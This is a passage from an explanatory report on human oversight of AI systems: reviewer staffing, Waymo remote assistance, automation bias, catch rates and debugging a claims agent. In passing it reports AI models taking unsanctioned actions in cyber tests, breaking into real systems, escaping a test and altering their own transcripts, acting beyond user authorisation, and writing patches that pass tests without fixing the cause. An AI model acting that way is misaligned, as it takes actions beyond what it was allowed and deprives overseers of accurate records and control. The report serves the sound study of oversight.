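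The smaller team will find fewer faults, and how many fewer depends on the escalation conditions. The table uses the 70% catch rate throughout, although a reviewer should catch more faults in ten minutes with a file than in three.

| Arrangement | Reviewers on duty | Faulty drafts found each day, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 84 | 140 |
| Selective, if escalation picks up 80% of the faults | 23 | about 115 |
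| Selective, if escalation picks up half | 23 | about 77 |
| Selective, if escalation is no better than chance | 23 | about 21 |

Depending on the escalation conditions, the same 23 people might find 21 faults a day or 115, so the insurer should probably work on those conditions before it hires anyone else. The sample adds little to these totals, and if staff draw it after the letters have gone out, they find its faults late. It is mainly for measurement. A sudden rise from the usual count of about seven faults a day in the sample to 20 shows that something has changed.

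Escalating the right drafts also makes full review harder to justify. If half of the faults are among the 500 escalated drafts, only about 1% of the other 9,500 are faulty. The loss per error would then have to exceed about $407, instead of $214, to justify checking all the remaining drafts.

### Peaks and interruptions

Twenty-three reviewers working six hours each provide 138 hours a day, and the selective plan needs 133 on an average day. If a storm doubles the escalated cases to 1,000 a day for five days, the work rises to 217 hours a day, and about 470 escalated cases go unread each day. By the end of the storm, about 2,400 are waiting. With fewer than five spare hours a day, the team would need about twelve weeks to clear them.

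The insurer could suspend its random sample during the storm and save 50 hours a day. The backlog would still grow, though more slowly, and the company would lose its measure of the agent's accuracy just when the agent was receiving unusual claims. Better precautions would be to train ordinary claims handlers to help with reviews and to decide beforehand which cases can wait.

Interruptions add work even on a quiet day. Like Bainbridge's plant operator, a handler who leaves her own work for an escalated claim first has to find out what has happened so far. If this takes two minutes each time, 500 escalations a day add almost 17 hours of work, and the team needs 25 people instead of 23. Handling similar cases together would save some of that time, but only when the cases can wait.

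### One person and many driverless cars

Staffing for live systems depends on how many of them one person can supervise. If each system needs help *r* times an hour and each request takes *t* minutes, one person can serve at most 60/(*r* × *t*) systems. If each car needs one minute of help an hour, for example, one person could serve at most 60 cars, assuming no breaks and no overlapping requests. The real limit is lower, and lower still if the person has to watch the cars continuously.

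Cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, send a question to a remote assistant when they need help deciding how to proceed. The assistant might suggest a way around an obstacle, for example. The driving system can accept or reject this advice, and the assistant does not steer the car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time on 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly one assistant for every 43 cars, although some of the cars would have been parked or charging. About half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

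Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or nearly 300 full-time jobs. Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides a week, so the assistants could have spent an average of at most about 1.8 minutes on each ride. They probably spent less, since some also deal with collisions and emergency services.

Researchers have found much lower limits. The California Senate Committee on Transportation (2026) analysed SB 1246, a bill whose March version required one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles. Its analysis cites studies recommending from two to twelve cars per person. In a recent study where people monitored simulated cars, the best ratio was five to seven cars per person. Nine was possible under some conditions, but performance might suffer during a surge. The committee's staff concluded that there was no agreed ratio.

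Participants in the recent study had to monitor the cars, whereas Waymo's assistants wait for requests, so these experiments don't show that Waymo has a sixth of the staff it needs. To judge Waymo's ratio, an outsider would need to know how often the cars request help and how long each answer takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies refused to say how often their assistants intervene.

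Escalation can also introduce errors. The same report describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Waymo had told the senator that its driving system could reject such advice, but it didn't in this case.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in these requests created a backlog, which in some cases delayed the answers and added to the congestion. More than a thousand cars froze, according to the Senate committee.

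A large fleet normally smooths out the demand for help, because cars run into problems such as roadworks independently of one another. The power cut made hundreds of cars send the same request at once. If 1,000 cars each need one minute from a pool of 70 assistants, the last car waits about 14 minutes, even if no cars in other cities need help. Some cars then reach another traffic signal without power and send another request.

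The delays affected people who had nothing to do with Waymo. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on the company's line for first responders. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a hearing summary from the county transportation authority (SFCTA), says that one ambulance lost 40 minutes and that Waymo vehicles blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Stopping and waiting for advice is a reasonable fail-safe for a single car on a quiet street, but it is much less safe when hundreds of cars do it during an emergency. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

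Waymo responded partly by changing its escalation rule. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, but then began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the load on assistants when they are busiest. It also leaves more of these decisions to the cars, so the change is an improvement only if they judge well enough when to cross.

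SB 1246 became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). The sponsor's office had said the version sent to the governor would, among other things, require companies to tell local authorities where their vehicles are during a system-wide failure and guarantee first responders an on-site contact.

Waymo's fleet had grown to about 4,000 by October, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. That fleet would need about 470 assistants on duty at February's ratio, nearly 2,900 at one assistant for every seven cars, and about 6,700 at one for every three. Waymo can stay near the low end only if its cars rarely need help and it can cope when many of them need it at once.

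## Reviewing what the system produces

A reviewer at the insurer has a draft decision, the claim file behind it and about three minutes to decide whether the draft can go out.

### Reviewing a single draft

It helps if she forms her own view of the claim before reading the agent's decision. She might look at the claimant's account, the policy and the repair invoice and jot down "pay, about $2,000". *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI models that look for security flaws in software, summarises earlier research, which found that people over-rely on an AI system less if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Deciding the whole claim independently would take 20 minutes, so she has to settle for a rough answer on routine claims.

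She then compares the draft with its sources. If the letter refuses a claim because the policy excludes gradual water damage, she reads that clause in the policy, since the agent may have quoted a real clause that doesn't apply. She repeats any calculation that software hasn't already checked. She also looks for omissions, such as a plumber's report that the draft never mentions. *For the record*, a review of tools that listen to medical consultations and draft the notes, explains that omissions are especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't on the page.

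Next she approves, corrects or rejects the draft and records her reason. An engineer can act on "applied the 2024 wording to a policy that began in 2026", but not on "wrong decision". The reason should go to whoever maintains the agent as well as into the claim file.

If the agent rewrites the draft, the reviewer has to check it again. In one task in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, participants had an agent turn a member's charges into a running total, treating approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. The agent's solution mishandled the refunds without any visible failure. Participants had to notice this, correct the logic and then verify the revised solution. Across 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects like this one, the study found that people could have the evidence of a defect in front of them and still not deal with it. Programmers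 told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they reviewed all of an agent's code again after every fix, because the agent might have changed something else.

### Catch rates and false alarms

If reviewers read all of the insurer's drafts and catch 70% of the 200 faulty decisions, they stop 140 and release the other 60.

They will also reject some sound drafts. If their false-alarm rate is 5%, they reject 490 of the 9,800 sound ones. That makes 630 rejections a day, and most of them are mistakes:

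140 / (140 + 490) ≈ 22%

Even careful reviewers can reject many sound drafts by mistake, because sound drafts outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1. If reviewers wrongly rejected only 1% of sound drafts, 41% of their rejections would still be wrong.

The 490 false alarms cost $9,800 a day, at $20 of extra work each. They may also make people take rejections less seriously. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated warning system. An engineer who finds that four out of five rejections are unfounded could easily start to ignore the reviewers too.

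A manager can't tell from the approval rate how well the reviewers are doing. These reviewers approve about 94% of drafts. A perfect reviewer would approve 98%, and someone who never opened a file could approve 100%. To measure what share of the faulty drafts they catch, the insurer needs drafts for which it already knows the right answer.

### Anthropic's test of people and a classifier

Anthropic ran a test of this sort on Claude Code, its coding agent, which had normally asked users to approve commands before running them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic thinks many users click through by reflex. That is plausible, but most commands are probably safe, so careful users would also approve nearly all of them. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, although people can reject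 a plan simply because they prefer a different one.

The test used 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

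Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six commands that the classifier allowed.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the figures compare different people and don't track anyone as they tired. The difference still fits the idea that people stop reading requests after approving dozens of harmless ones.

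The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, but the test was fairly narrow. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, and a developer protecting her company's database might look harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The comparison also lacked a false-alarm rate, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

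Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions sampled from the company's own staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The user may judge this better than the classifier, because she knows what she meant. Some of the 52 cases were in the set because an employee had refused the action.

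Anthropic has an interest in the result. It published the test while making auto mode the default, and it sells the models that customers can then leave running for hours. It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

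A claims reviewer's catch rate probably won't be 13.6%, because she has a file to read and reviewing is her job, whereas a permission request interrupts someone who is trying to do something else. But the insurer would have reason to worry if its reviewers approved drafts as quickly as people approve commands.

### Errors that are hard to see

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on how the kind of error and the design of the task affect checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites it in its discussion of automation bias. The 2,784 participants, all online workers in the United States, each checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures, so they knew which ones were wrong. They scored each person on the last seven,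 four of which contained errors.

Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of errors in which the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Another figure was correct, but seeing why took some knowledge of how companies count emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

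The insurer's overall catch rate could hide a difference like this. If reviewers catch 31% of the 40 daily refusals that misread the same policy clause, and 80% of the other faulty decisions, the overall rate is still 70%, but the misread clause accounts for about 28 of the 60 faulty decisions that go out. Teaching reviewers that clause, or repairing the agent, would do more good than telling everyone to be more careful.

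Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, which the researchers attribute to the extra effort. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though this difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, so participants had unusually few chances to raise false alarms. At the insurer, where 98% of drafts are sound, making reviewers write out a correction could prevent many false alarms, but it would also let more faults through.

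Offering a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. The researchers suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small. Participants who had been more sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, and its results can't show that making people more sceptical would make them better reviewers.

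### Errors that are rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have documented this "prevalence effect" in radiology and airport baggage screening. The paper analyses an experiment in which university students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of them, even though the experimenters had told them the proportion.

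As cancerous cells become rarer, people become more likely to answer "healthy", so they miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. Only 2% of the insurer's drafts are faulty, so reviewers who see hundreds of sound drafts in a row may come to catch fewer than 70% of the faulty ones and wrongly flag fewer than 5% of the sound ones. Claims reviewers have more information than students glancing at cells for course credit, so the 51% figure shouldn't apply to them directly, but there is little reason to think they are immune to the effect.

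Academic reviewers can miss rare faults too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw. Peer reviewers judge a paper's originality and importance as well as its correctness, so finding mistakes was only part of their task. A claims reviewer who has three minutes to consider tone, policy wording and payment must also judge several things at once.

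### Whether expertise protects people

Automation bias can make people follow bad advice, such as a refusal the agent should never have drafted. It can also make them overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Researchers disagree about how strongly it affects experts.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that many studies reporting automation bias used crowd workers, who had no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend and often wanted to finish quickly. Studies in which experts did something close to their real work found much weaker bias or none.

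There is good reason to distrust catch rates from online experiments, but experts can be badly misled too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. More experienced radiologists did better but were still affected.

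Human review can also work well. *For the record* reports that review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It helps that doctors were at the consultation, so they already have a view of what the note should contain, and that the drafts are wrong so often that nobody would expect them to be right.

Rarer errors are a better test of reviewers. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked with that draft removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in. A catch rate can't be estimated from a single error, but an insurer should expect its newest reviewers to miss errors like this one.

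A better AI system can lead people to review its output less carefully. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which recruiters using a higher-quality AI system read CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters using a deliberately imperfect one.

Some reduction in checking is reasonable when a system improves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models mathematically how long a person should spend on each draft. In the model, a reviewer who knows the true error rate checks less as the system gets better. Until checking is no longer worthwhile, the improvement saves her time but leaves the share of released work that is faulty unchanged. The paper's own experiment used AI models as reviewers, so it isn't evidence about people.

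The danger is that she overestimates the system. In one of Lijo's examples, finding an existing fault takes five minutes on average. A reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but she loses about 33 minutes overall when the time someone later spends dealing with the extra faults is included. If she believes the error rate is ten times its true value, she loses only about seven. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they give the insurer a reason to tell reviewers the agent's measured error rate for each type of claim instead of letting them guess.

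### Shortcuts

The programmers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely had time to check everything an agent produced, so they used several shortcuts, which work well in some cases and badly in others.

Five of the 17 relied on the agent's plan, and if it looked right, they took it as a fair guide to what the agent had done. One said he didn't care what happened in between. Relying on the plan saves a lot of reading, but an agent can write a sensible plan and then not follow it. A claims reviewer takes the same risk if she reads the agent's explanation of a refusal without opening the policy.

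Participants also treated passing tests as proof that code was correct. One argued that if people could guarantee good test cases, nobody would need to look at the code. Good test cases are hard to guarantee, because tests catch only the faults their author thought of. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

Skimming was also common. One programmer scanned the list of functions and questioned any that seemed unnecessary, and another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. Such methods can reveal that a whole component is missing, but they are unlikely to reveal that the code adds a refund it should subtract.

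People also deferred to the agent on subjects they didn't know. A programmer who had learned the language Go within the past month used an agent to write a feature in it, read every line and decided the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, though agreement is useful evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

Agents produce more than people can read closely, so some shortcuts are unavoidable, and Dhanorkar and colleagues don't regard these habits as laziness. The insurer should decide which shortcuts to allow. For instance, it could let reviewers trust an automatic invoice check on a windscreen claim but require them to open the policy before approving any refusal.

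### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer seems an easy way to catch more faults. If she rereads every draft that the first reviewer approved, and her mistakes are independent, she catches 70% of the remaining 60 faults. Only 18 then go out, and the combined catch rate is 91%:

1 − (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.91

This takes another 79 people on duty, and they also reject more drafts that have no faults. The insurer could instead ask a colleague to reread only the rejected drafts, and hold back a draft only if both reviewers reject it. That removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets through faults that the first reviewer caught.

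| Arrangement | Faulty drafts stopped | Faulty drafts released | Sound drafts rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 140 | 60 | 490 | 22% |
| A colleague rereads approved drafts; either can reject | 182 | 18 | about 956 | 16% |
| A colleague rereads rejected drafts; both must reject | 98 | 102 | about 25 | 80% |

These figures assume independence, which is rare in practice. Two people with the same training, reading the same persuasive draft, tend to miss the same things. If reviewers catch 80% of ordinary faults but only 31% of misread clauses, a second reading leaves about 25 faults instead of 18, and roughly 19 of those are misread clauses. In the extreme case, where everybody catches the same 140 faults and misses the other 60, the second reviewer finds nothing new. She may also read less carefully if she knows a colleague has already approved the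 draft.

Majority votes can do harm. If each of three people has a chance *p* of judging a case correctly, and they judge independently, the chance that at least two are right is:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

When *p* is below one half, this is smaller than *p*. Three reviewers who each catch 31% of misread clauses would catch only 23% by majority vote. Epping and colleagues found this pattern in the student data, where a majority of seven students missed more cancers than a typical student did alone when 10% of cells were cancerous. Letting any one of the three reviewers reject a draft would catch 67% of the misread clauses, but would also raise many more false alarms.

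Agreement between reviewers isn't good evidence that they are right. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently assessed 60 test cases from an AI application and agreed on 83% of them. The paper's measure of agreement beyond chance was only 0.36, where 1 is perfect, which implies that they would have agreed on about 74% by chance, given how often each person passed a case. If two reviewers at the insurer each approved 94% of drafts at random, they would both approve about 88% of them.

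Giving one reviewer more time could achieve as much as adding a second. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding a fault rises with time, but more and more slowly. If a reviewer catches 70% of faults in three minutes, she catches 91% in six, the same share as two independent reviewers who spend three minutes each. But the model assumes that anyone who looks long enough will find the fault, and a reviewer who doesn't understand a clause may miss the fault however long she looks. In the emissions experiment, time spent barely correlated with accuracy, although slower participants did somewhat better once the researchers controlled for differences such as age and attitudes to AI.

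The insurer can make a second review more independent by hiding the first reviewer's decision and giving the second reviewer a different task, such as calculating the payment from the file without seeing the letter.

### Helping reviewers catch more

Planting known errors is the most direct way to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport scanners do this by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to the scan of an ordinary bag. Margondai and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI oversight because it lets an organisation measure its detection rate. If the insurer planted 50 faulty drafts a day for 20 days, it could estimate its overall catch rate to within about three percentage points. It should base the planted faults on real ones, including misread clauses, because a test made of typing errors would overstate the catch rate. It also has to make sure no planted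 draft reaches a customer.

Planted cases can also change how people judge. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by classifying medical images. A third of the pictures had known answers, and participants learned whether they had got those right. In the remaining pictures, 20% of cells were cancerous throughout the experiment. Participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of cancers when the share in the known pictures was also 20%. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, participants missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms.

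Whether the insurer should want this depends on the type of claim. Raising the catch rate by one percentage point stops two more faulty decisions a day, while raising the false-alarm rate by one point holds up 98 more sound ones. If each false alarm costs $20, raising both rates by one point is worthwhile only when a faulty decision costs more than $980, which would be true of house-fire claims but not windscreen claims.

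The researchers got a better result by asking people how likely each cell was to be cancerous instead of asking for a yes or no. They averaged nine answers and used the known pictures to correct people's tendency to guess too low. When 20% of the known pictures were cancerous, this method missed about 9% of cancers, compared with 28% for a vote among nine yes-or-no answers, and false alarms were only about 3%. Few insurers could afford nine readings of a claim, but one reviewer could mark a draft as "30% likely to be wrong" instead of approving it, and the insurer could send such drafts to a specialist.

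The evidence for rotating reviewers is less direct. Anthropic's testers did worse after many requests, and Bainbridge warned about long periods of quiet watching, so shorter sessions and changes of task are sensible. Neither shows how long a session should be, or whether moving a reviewer from roof claims to windscreen claims restores her attention. The insurer could find out by comparing how many planted errors reviewers catch in their first and last hours.

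Deciding before seeing the agent's answer is better supported, but it takes the most time, so it suits the random sample and the most serious refusals.

Explanations are less dependable. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when they had to read a long record of the agent's steps. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. An insurer could easily be misled if it judged such a tool by asking its reviewers whether they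 liked it.

Giving reviewers fewer and more doubtful drafts has a clearer effect on how often their rejections are right. If the 500 escalated drafts contain 100 faults, half of the day's total, reviewers with the same 70% catch rate and 5% false-alarm rate would stop 70 faults and wrongly reject 20 sound drafts, so 78% of their rejections would be right instead of 22%. Faults would also no longer be rare, which should make reviewers more alert to them.

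But doubtful cases tend to be difficult, and reviewers may catch fewer than 70% of the faults in them. Margondai and colleagues discuss an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI systems did better, on average, than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them helped when the person was better at the task than the AI system, and hurt when the AI system was better. Most of the experiments used older, simpler systems, and their results varied widely, but they still add to the case for having specialists decide doubtful subsidence claims.

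## Tracing failures and correcting them

Reviewers at the insurer keep rejecting drafts in which the agent has refused a water-damage claim under the 2024 policy wording, although the customer's policy began in 2026. About 40 of the day's 200 faulty drafts have this fault, and reviewers miss about 28 of those 40. A debugger has to find out why the agent uses the wrong wording and fix the problem.

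### How debugging an AI system differs

When ordinary software fails, a programmer can usually reproduce the failure by entering the same data again, then trace it to a faulty line of code. But an AI agent may decide the same claim correctly one time and wrongly the next. When AISI ran one cyber test 43 times, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

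There is usually no single line to correct, either. Nobody wrote a line telling the agent to apply the 2024 wording. Its decision depended on its instructions, the documents it retrieved, the results its tools returned and the billions of numbers that make up the model.

A fix can also cause new errors, since a new instruction may affect every case the agent handles. If an engineer tells the agent to be more cautious about refusing water-damage claims, it may start paying claims that the policy excludes.

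### Containing the harm and keeping the record

The insurer should limit the harm without waiting to understand the cause. It can hold every refusal of a water-damage claim until a specialist has read the policy. Switching off the whole agent would be excessive for a fault in 0.4% of its drafts. If there are 120 such refusals a day and each takes ten minutes to check, the reviews will take 20 hours a day and need between three and four reviewers.

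Stopping new errors doesn't help customers who already have a wrong decision. If the fault went unnoticed for 30 days, about 840 people received wrongful refusals, and the insurer has to find them and reopen their claims. When an agent acts outside the company, someone may also have to warn the people affected. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic notified each agency, although it judged the impact to be minimal.

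The debugger also needs to save the evidence before anyone changes the system. For each failed claim, she keeps the file as it stood at the time, the agent's exact instructions, the model version and settings, every document the search returned, every tool call and its result, and the reviewer's correction. Without the search results, she might never learn that the agent had found two versions of the policy.

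The agent shouldn't be able to edit these records. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses an incident in which AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI. The outside investigators relied mainly on the agents' transcripts, some of which the agents had altered, and could not query the main model afterwards. A deployer that rents its model from a developer faces a milder version of this access problem, because the developer may retire the version that failed.

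### Reproducing the failure and finding similar cases

The debugger takes one failed claim and runs it 20 times in a copy of the system that cannot send letters. The agent applies the 2024 wording in 12 runs and the correct wording in the other eight, so she can now compare good and bad runs of the same claim.

She also needs the failure rate across many claims. The insurer receives about 500 water-damage claims a day under 2026 policies, so 40 wrongful refusals a day is a rate of 8%. She collects 200 such claims, each with an expert's decision. The agent wrongly refuses 16 of them, which is also 8%. She will use this figure to judge any repair.

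Software can group rejected drafts by the reasons reviewers gave, but similar drafts may have different causes, and a single cause can produce several kinds of failure. The old wording might lead the agent to pay some claims that the new wording excludes, and customers rarely report overpayments. So the debugger should search for the suspected cause as well as the symptom, by listing every decision that cites a wording from the wrong year.

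A search can miss cases too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for tests in which its models had broken into real computer systems. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

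### Finding the cause

Dhanorkar and colleagues list misread requests, trouble with external tools and lost context among the common reasons agents fail. They also cite studies in which people who hand work to coding agents spend more effort monitoring and debugging them. To find the cause of a failure, the person debugging changes one thing at a time and runs the claim again.

| Possible cause | What the debugger tries | Result |
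|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tells the agent to use the wording that applied when the policy began | 8 failures in 20 runs, compared with 12 before |
| Retrieved data | Puts the 2026 wording into the claim file by hand | No failures in 20 runs |
| Tools | Reads what the search tool returned in the original runs | The 2024 wording came first in all 12 failed runs |
| Model | Runs the same claim with another model | 11 failures in 20 runs |
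| Surrounding process | Asks how new policy wordings get into the system | Staff upload them without marking which policies they cover |

The agent writes its own search query, which varies slightly between runs, and sometimes the tool ranks the old wording first. The agent was reading the wrong document correctly, but reviewers thought it was misreading the clause. The underlying fault is in the company's process, so the error will probably happen again when the 2027 wording arrives.

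Asking the agent why it refused the claim can't replace these experiments, because the agent might confidently cite the exclusion for gradual damage and never mention the search.

A failure can have causes at several levels that need different fixes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's cybersecurity incidents partly to poor operational security. A configuration error connected a supposedly closed environment to the internet in tests run by an outside partner. But Anthropic also blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Closing the connection would have prevented the break-ins in those tests, but it wouldn't have changed how the models behave when they have internet access.

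### Choosing a repair

The insurer has five main options. The costs and times below are rough, and they depend on the system.

| Repair | Cost | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Low, apart from re-testing | Hours | Potentially every case, including those the agent already handles well |
| Add a blocking rule | Low to build, but people must handle the blocked cases | Hours or days | Only cases that match the rule |
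| Improve the data | Moderate; needs someone who knows the subject | Days or weeks | Every case that uses the data |
| Retrain the model | High; needs examples, computing and extensive tests | Weeks or months | Potentially all of the model's behaviour |
| Withdraw the agent | High, because people must take back its work | Minutes | Every case, good or bad |

A blocking rule suits the first day. Software can hold any refusal that cites a wording from the wrong year, which is more precise than holding every water-damage refusal. But the rule doesn't improve the agent, and it misses letters that don't state which wording they rely on.

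The lasting fix is to label each wording with the dates it covers and have the search tool return only the one that applies. Deleting the 2024 wording would be quicker, but the agent still needs it for customers who report an old loss late. Deleting it is an easy mistake to make because the agent would still pass every test in a set containing only 2026 policies.

Retraining would be a poor choice here, since the other model failed about as often. It can also be less thorough than it looks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. After such a repair, safe answers to the usual questions are weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Retraining a model to change its aims is harder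 still, and alignment researchers work on that problem.

### Testing the repair

Suppose the debugger had only changed the instructions, and the number of wrongful refusals in her 200 test claims had fallen from 16 to 9, or from 8% to 4.5%. Even if the change had no effect, a gap at least this large between two runs of 200 claims would turn up about one time in seven.

A standard formula gives the number of trials she needs with each version. If *p*₁ is the failure rate before the repair and *p*₂ the rate after it, then:

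*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there. To confirm a fall from 8% to 4.5%, she needs about 750 claims with each version. Confirming a fall to 2% takes about 200, and a fall to 6% about 2,500. Running both versions on the same claims usually reduces these numbers somewhat.

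After the search repair, the agent makes no such errors in the 200 claims. If its failure rate were still 8%, the chance of this result would be less than one in ten million, so the repair has clearly helped. But by the 3/*n* rule for clean tests, the remaining rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about seven wrongful refusals a day. The debugger could run several hundred more claims, and software can do most of the grading by comparing dates.

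She also needs to re-run the insurer's permanent test set, which covers other kinds of claim, and to try cases that she didn't use while designing the repair. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a paper by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet from the software company 1Password, shows why. The researchers had two AI models repair six serious security flaws in real software. The models often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added fragile code that passed the tests without dealing with the cause. Some repairs also changed how the software behaved. The researchers chose complex flaws, so the low success rate they found shouldn't apply to simple repairs, and it may not apply to newer models. But any debugger who designs a repair around a set of tests risks passing those tests without fixing the cause.

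If the repair works, the insurer's faulty drafts fall from 200 a day to about 160. The number that reach customers falls from 60 to 32, because reviewers were missing most of the old-wording refusals. The reviewers' overall catch rate rises from 70% to 80%, although they work no differently. The insurer should keep the blocking rule as an alarm, since a sudden run of blocked letters would mean the fault had returned, perhaps after a new model or a new policy wording.

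### Three overlapping faults in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, Anthropic received complaints that its coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses could make the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower quality and much shorter waits on most tasks. When users complained, the company made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default. It restored the high default on 7 April.

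On 26 March, engineers tried to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to clear the agent's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and use tools oddly.

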